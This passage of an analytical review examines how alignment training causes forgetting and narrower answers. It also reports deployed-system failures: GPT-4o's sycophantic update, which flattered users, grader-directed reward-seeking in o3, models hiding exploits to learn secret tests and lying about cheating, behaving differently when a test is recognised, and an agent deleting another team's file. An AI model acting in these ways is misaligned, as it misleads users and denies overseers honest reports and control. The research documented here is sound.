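Only the term with $\bar r_w - \bar r_l$ requires the policy to treat the two responses differently. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 widens the margin by 2, although the policy has learned nothing about why one response is better. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with large length gaps produce large updates that carry little information about quality.

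Their other factor is the starting model's own preference, measured by average log-probability per token. If the model already strongly favors the preferred response, the pair teaches it little but still changes its parameters. If it strongly favors the rejected response, training has to reverse something it learned earlier. DPO still trains on the redundant pairs because it weights each pair by how far training has changed the two probabilities, not by the original gap between them. Before the first update nothing has changed, so every pair starts with the same weight.

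This reasoning makes forgetting plausible but not certain. To test the reasoning, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by each factor, divided them into fifths and trained a separate policy on each fifth. The table gives the loss in average ability, in points.

| Fifth of the pairs | Sorted by prior preference | Sorted by length gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 |
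| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 |

The fifths were equal in size and used the same kind of binary label, yet forgetting varied from 0.08 to 3.48 points. The pairs with the most lopsided prior preferences also improved the policy's preference accuracy the least, by 1.75 points compared with 3.33 for the lowest-risk fifth.

BALIGN, the selection method that Kim and colleagues propose, combines these two factors with a measure of how closely a pair's vocabulary matches general-ability data. Vocabulary overlap predicted how much the policy learned but not how much it forgot, although they had expected it to cause interference too. BALIGN kept almost all of the model's ability and needed no new human judgments, only the text of the pairs, a sample of general data and one pass through the starting model.

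PD, another method in the comparison, uses finer judgments by training separate reward models on several narrower preferences and keeping the pairs on which they agree most strongly. The policy learned as much from PD's pairs as from BALIGN's, but PD's pairs caused twice as much forgetting as random ones. They also caused more forgetting than random pairs in the three other comparisons, which covered harmlessness and a second model, though in one the difference was negligible. This shows that knowing more about the criteria behind a preference doesn't automatically identify pairs that preserve other abilities. It doesn't test training on finer labels, because the selected pairs still had binary labels.

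The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost only 2.3 points of average ability when trained on all the helpfulness pairs. Its GSM8K score fell from 84.1 to 83.9, while Llama's fell by 8.6 points on the same labels. Differences of a point or less between methods are uncertain because the researchers report no repeated runs and the programming test has only 164 problems. Preference accuracy also doesn't measure whether people would like the trained policy's responses.

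### One task collapses and another survives

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with eight random seeds. Yuan wrote the analysis plan before running six of them, although the only record of the plan's date is Yuan's own repository. The training used a version of DPO that compares average log-probability per token, which removes the length term from the margin. It also included a term to keep the preferred responses likely, and adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters.

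Each of the three tests had 160 items about US company filings. Depending on the test, the model had to extract three fields from a passage, write a structured call to a software tool, or route a question by choosing one of five labels.

| Task | Before | After | Average change | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 | −3.8 to +2.5 |
| Tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −6.3 to −1.9 |
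| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −45.0 to −16.9 |

Yuan had decided to count an ability as preserved if it changed by no more than 5 points in either direction. Extraction met this standard and routing clearly failed it. The small loss on tool calls was real, but the data couldn't rule out that it was slightly larger than 5 points.

These preference pairs are an example of coarse labeling. In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the preferred response was a long analysis, and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers, dates and section references. The label doesn't record whether the long response was preferred for its facts or its style. A finer label could have separated the two, and might have prevented the damage if the policy had simply become long-winded.

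The routing errors don't fit that explanation well. Partway through training, about 20% of the answers were invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", which have the right capitals and underscores but aren't one of the five options. Yuan found that these labels drew on the financial vocabulary of the questions and showed no sign of the long-winded style. By the end of training, invented labels had fallen to 11% of answers, but wrong choices among the valid labels had risen to 26%.

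Yuan makes no causal claim, since three tasks are too few to separate the possible reasons. Routing had the format least like the long analyses in the preference data, which may have contributed to its decline. But the fine-tuning just before preference training included examples of routing and tool calls, the two tasks that got worse, and none in the extraction format. Recently learned skills may be easier to disrupt. Extraction may have avoided a decline partly because many of its test items shared companies and filing sections with the preference pairs.

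The study also shows that a test can exaggerate forgetting. At one point in training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% when measured by exact matching. Most of the apparent errors were changes of form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% once Yuan counted these as correct. Some of the losses that other studies report may also be changes in how the model writes its answers.

### Forgetting without preference labels

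Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They are not obviously different in structure from earlier chat models, as Wang, Yu and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Their extra skill comes from further training, and later training can weaken it.

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training models to reason made them less safe, and that safety training then made them safer but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The researchers used two sets of example responses for the safety training: DirectRefusal and SafeChain, which contains responses from a large reasoning model. DirectRefusal restored more safety than SafeChain but reduced accuracy more. Training on either set teaches the model to imitate the examples, without comparing responses or rewarding them.

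*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* shows the same thing in an ordinary chat model and allows a comparison with DPO. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for safety on 10,000 examples, then measured its resistance to harmful requests (StrongReject), instruction following (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Safety training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
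| Imitating examples | 97.3 | 57.1 | 70.0 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO, general data mixed in | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO, weights averaged | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO, orthogonal gradients | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Imitation lowered the model's instruction-following score by about 10 points, so forgetting can happen without preference labels. DPO lowered it by 26 points at almost the same level of safety, so the labels, or the way DPO uses them, may make forgetting worse. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, imitation lowered instruction following more than DPO did (7.0 points compared with 1.1), but it also raised the safety score far more (45.7 points compared with 18.8).

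The orthogonal-gradient method tries to remove the part of each safety update that would disturb other abilities. It calculates the gradients of the model's loss on small sets of general examples and builds perpendicular unit vectors $u_j$ that span them. It then subtracts from the safety gradient $g$ everything that lies along those vectors:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\,u_j.$$

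A small step along $\tilde g$ leaves the loss on the general examples unchanged to first order. The researchers needed only 100 to 200 examples for each vector, but they had to recalculate the vectors regularly as the model changed. In the table, the method beats weight averaging on all three tests. Its safety score is 12 points lower than plain DPO's, so some of the ability it preserved may reflect weaker safety training. Mixing in general data also preserved ability, but it erased nearly all of the safety gain.

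The paper's headline averages are less informative because they combine percentage changes from very different starting points. In one case, a rise from 1.9% to 3.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, counts as a 73% gain and outweighs a 14% loss on instruction following.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After DPO, instruction following fell by 29% of its starting value in the smallest model, 4% in the middle one and 2% in the largest. This fits the advantage Bai and colleagues reported for larger models, but the smallest model also gained the most in safety. Across the six combinations of model size and training method, the three with the largest losses in instruction following, in points, also had the three largest gains in safety. How much safer the training made each model may therefore explain much of the apparent effect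 of size.

Other researchers working on reasoning models have mostly changed the training examples or protected certain parameters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and another that builds examples to activate safety knowledge the model already has. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) comes closer to testing whether more criteria help, since it trains with several automatically checkable rewards. But it also adds a preliminary fine-tuning round and selects training examples of moderate difficulty, so any improvement couldn't be attributed to the number of rewards.

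### A narrower range of answers

Alignment training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped them by shared wording. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5% with the version trained to follow instructions. When all the answers agree, methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary can't distinguish a correct answer from a repeated mistake.

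The two versions of Qwen3 differ by all the training done between them, so comparing them doesn't show which stage caused the loss. Liu therefore measured another model after each stage. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 0.0% at first, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In Tulu-3, which went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the share was only 0.5%. Models trained on binary preference pairs can thus lose very different amounts of variety, although these two also differed in other ways. The measured loss also depends heavily on how answers are compared. In the largest test, Liu found that all the answers fell into one group for 40% of questions when compared by wording, and for 79% when compared by numerical representations of meaning.

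This narrowing can occur without coarse labels, because optimizing even a perfect reward under a KL penalty concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers to a question. If the reward scores them all the same, each keeps its 10% probability. If a finer reward scores one answer 0.2 points higher than the rest, that answer's probability rises to 45% with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$. A finer reward could therefore reduce variety by breaking ties between acceptable answers.

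### The survey's claim and its source

Lin and colleagues define the alignment tax as the forgetting of abilities from pretraining, call it "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue", and measure it on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation. Song cites their paper for the claim that a unified reward causes the tax by favoring easy goals over harder ones. The paper doesn't support that explanation, because the abilities they measured weren't goals within the reward.

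In their main comparisons, they also varied how they trained or merged the model. They didn't compare binary labels with finer ones, one criterion with several, or a single reward with separate rewards. The study therefore can't show that scalar rewards or coarse labels cause the tax, even though forgetting occurred in a pipeline that used both.

Song repeats the claim twice without citing further evidence, saying that a single number loses important nuances and can't represent the full range of trade-offs. The survey's examples of the alignment tax are losses from trade-offs, not from forgetting.

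Translation could also be treated as a quality that the reward leaves out, like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and that omission would matter for forgetting. But the natural remedy would be to add translation examples to training, as Ouyang and colleagues in effect did by mixing in ordinary text, because rating the coffee-machine answers separately for accuracy, relevance and completeness would still provide no information about French.

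### Rival causes and the missing experiment

Several other causes have better support, though none explains every result. One plausible cause is training on a narrow range of text, since training on ordinary text restored much of the ability InstructGPT had lost. Yet Yuan's model kept its extraction ability without any preference pairs for that task, and got slightly worse at tool calls despite having 171 pairs for them.

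Parameter drift would explain why it helps to average in the old weights or to block updates in certain directions. The direction of the change seems to matter more than the number of parameters changed, because Yuan's model lost 30 points on routing after training altered only a tiny fraction of its parameters. Length gaps contributed to forgetting in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but Yuan's version of DPO removed their direct effect on the margin.

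The strength of optimization also matters. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, forgetting grew as the reward rose, and Kim and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty generally preserved more ability. The amount of data doesn't determine the loss by itself. Kim and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, which trained on only 5% of the pairs, and Llama still lost 5.2 points of average ability, almost as much as with the full set.

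Coarse labels could lead to lost abilities through any of these causes. They might reward length when annotators wanted detail, or require more training before the policy learns what people prefer. The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, in which sentence-level rewards reduced fluency less than a single reward for the whole text. But that experiment used only one criterion and didn't test abilities such as mathematics or translation.

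None of these studies varied only the detail in the labels while keeping the responses and training budget the same. HelpSteer2 would suit such an experiment because its annotators rated each response on five attributes. Researchers could turn those ratings into three kinds of label: which response is better overall, how much better it is, and how the two compare on each attribute. Because all three would come from the same ratings, the annotators' mistakes would stay the same. The prompts, responses, starting model and number of updates should also stay the same, and the researchers would test unrelated abilities throughout training.

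Researchers would then need to compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model and at equal quality as judged by people. If finer labels protect other abilities directly, policies trained on them should keep more of those abilities at the same divergence. If only the divergence matters, the policies should lose equal amounts at the same divergence, but finer labels could still help by letting a policy reach a given quality with less divergence.

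Giving each policy the same annotation budget would not isolate the effect of label detail. If detailed labels cost twice as much, the policy trained on them would get half as many pairs, and having fewer pairs may itself reduce forgetting. Each condition would also need several runs, since losses on Yuan's routing task ranged from 17 to 45 points when only the random seed changed.

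## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used small models, narrow tasks or other models as judges. Released systems can show whether the same failures happen in products that hundreds of millions of people use. These systems are much less useful for finding the causes, because developers usually change several things at once and publish only part of what they know.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

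On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including that ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

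OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

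Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 1 point of total reward, and each of three changes cuts the lead by 0.4. After any one change the honest answer still leads by 0.6, but after all three it trails by 0.2. Testing the changes separately would reveal nothing wrong. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's two accounts don't give the real weights.)

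OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem too. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later said that decision was wrong.

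The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this failure. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just added the thumbs ratings to the reward. OpenAI was therefore checking the policy partly with the same kind of feedback that had trained it, whereas Gao and colleagues had a separate gold reward to check against.

Journalists have since described a more deliberate decision. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, a version labeled "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often. OpenAI's model behavior team warned that it was too sycophantic, but management released it to prioritize engagement. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, though, people who had used the model warned OpenAI, and it gave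 more weight to the metrics.

### Label, source, weight and test

A thumbs-up is coarser than an ordinary preference label because it rates one response without comparing it to another. It doesn't show whether the user liked the answer's accuracy or liked being told they were right. But a finer scale would probably have changed little, since the same users would presumably still have given flattery a high score on a scale of 1 to 10. Separate ratings for honesty and usefulness might have helped more, although the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study let their overall impressions affect their answers to specific questions.

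The source of the labels looks more important than their level of detail. Users rate a response soon after reading it, usually before they find out whether the advice was good. Among other fixes, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes when and how it measures approval but not necessarily in how much detail. Asking hired annotators instead of users wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since Sharma and colleagues found that crowdworkers' labels also rewarded agreement with the user.

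OpenAI's explanation also suggests that the weight given to the thumbs data was part of the problem. The company still considered the data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The same binary ratings might have done no harm at a lower weight, if the primary signal was what had kept sycophancy in check. The lack of a sycophancy test let the model reach the public but didn't make it sycophantic.

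To measure how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, OpenAI would have to retrain the update without the thumbs signal, then with the signal at a lower weight, and then without the changes to memory and data. Neither of its accounts reports such a comparison. The system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, so the update can explain only the increase. The episode is strong evidence that a model can win users' approval while serving them worse, but it only weakly supports the claim that binary labels were the cause.

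OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy tests, and to let volunteers try some models early. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and added the score to training as a reward signal. It also continued to use coarse user feedback for some purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each request and learns from how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced further evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the model.

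Outsiders couldn't easily judge OpenAI's fixes for sycophancy. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details and hadn't arranged independent verification. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide concern and that fully addressing it would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

### A habit traced to one reward signal

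OpenAI has had more success tracing a stranger and less harmful habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was roughly 78 times as common per response for them as for other users.

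The investigators compared how each reward signal scored responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favoring responses with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet the model's use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. According to OpenAI, training spread the style beyond that personality, and developers then reused some of the model's goblin-filled responses as examples for later training.

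This reward had a narrow purpose and was separate from the others, so dividing quality into criteria didn't prevent the problem. It did make the problem easier to trace, because the investigators could check which signal gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures. An audit like this would be much harder with only one score for overall quality. Goblins became less common after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, though this wasn't a controlled experiment. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and OpenAI resorted to a written instruction to suppress goblins in its coding tool.

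### Votes between anonymous models

Companies also compete for public preference labels on Chatbot Arena, where users see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Within two years of its 2023 launch, the site had hosted millions of comparisons among more than 400 models, according to Contrary Research. A model's rank comes from these votes, so anything that wins votes raises its rank, whether or not it makes the response better.

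Length and formatting sway them considerably. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the team that ran the arena, describes a correction called style control. In essence, it adds measurements of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma^{\top}(s_A - s_B)\big),$$

where $r_A$ is model A's rating, $s_A$ describes the length and formatting of its response, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of those features on votes. Suppose A wins 57% of its votes against B, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.3. If A's longer, more heavily formatted responses are worth 0.4, its corrected rating is 0.1 below B's, and it would be expected to win only 48% of votes between responses of the same style. The arena's ranking did change after the correction.

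In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative a response sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, on a rival leaderboard, describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time has nothing to do with what a response says, but a vote reflects it along with everything else that influenced the voter.

These corrections work because the responses are still available after the vote, so researchers can measure features that the vote doesn't record. Like ODIN's length correction, though, style control can't detect factual errors. It can also remove real differences in quality when they correlate with style. Arena, as the operator now calls itself, acknowledges that its sentiment analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Longer answers may also be better.

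Surge AI argues that arena users don't check facts when they vote and that no statistical adjustment can make up for it. Surge AI sells data labeling, so it has an interest in the argument, but independent evidence shows a similar weakness. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring several criteria separately made language-model judges significantly better, particularly on factual accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations. More criteria seem to help mainly when the judge can assess them.

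Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta advertised an arena score for an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the version it released for download. The arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. The dispute was mostly about disclosure, but tuning for votes also makes a ranking a less reliable measure of general quality.

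### Passing the tests without doing the task

When developers train models to write code or use software tools, the coarse signal often comes from a program instead of a person. A response earns the reward if it passes the tests, even by exploiting a flaw in them. The share of tests passed would be a finer score, but a model that can read or alter the tests could raise that too. Information about how the model got its result would be more useful.

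*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes particular hacks from a broader tendency called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect by observing the model's behavior, because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

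The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which graders favored code style A and users favored style B. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy used style A 70% of the time and the second used it 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. Changing only the belief about the grader would have given an ambiguous result, since a helpful model might assume that users wanted the same thing.

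Researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. They then tested honesty with a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

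| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader said to reward completion | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. The model may therefore be less honest when no grader is present than it is in tests.

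Training on hacks seems to strengthen the tendency. The gap averaged 33 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. A similar but weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 moved far less. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training environments as evidence that training on overt hacks increases misaligned behavior on unfamiliar prompts. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, reduces the mismatch between the instructions and the behavior the reward encourages, but it can still have undesirable side effects.

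None of this shows that the pass-or-fail reward is the cause, since the o3 experiment didn't compare it with a more detailed one. A better reward would reduce the number of cases in which the grader and the developer disagree, but a model that had learned to pursue the grader's approval could pursue a detailed rubric just as readily. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that training against bad behavior may change only what such a model believes graders reward.

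The versions of o3 they tested were never released, but they also review evidence from models that were. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. On METR's standard setup, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model. Anthropic reported signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A reward-seeking model would need this awareness, though awareness alone isn't cheating.

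### How often current models cheat

Published rates of cheating vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (ICML 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Depending on the model, they took the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more than the related model DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. Making the environments harder to exploit reduced the cheating.

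Results were worse on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models the UK AI Security Institute examined had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks for the security company Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. Telling them not to cheat, listing the forbidden methods and threatening automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But in four models, instructions against cheating increased it.

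A model's behavior can depend as much on what it sees other models do as on its instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. No reward changed during these experiments, so a model trained on the same signal can cheat at very different rates in different settings.

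The most recent figures are more encouraging for some developers. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

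| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, so current training methods don't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But these rates don't show whether the better developers used more detailed rewards, sealed off their tests, trained directly against cheating or did all three. The rates also can't be compared directly with the earlier figures, because Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

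A low score could also partly reflect the model recognizing a test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can still detect an artificial situation. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflicting wishes of a grader and a user directly in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code as the user wanted.
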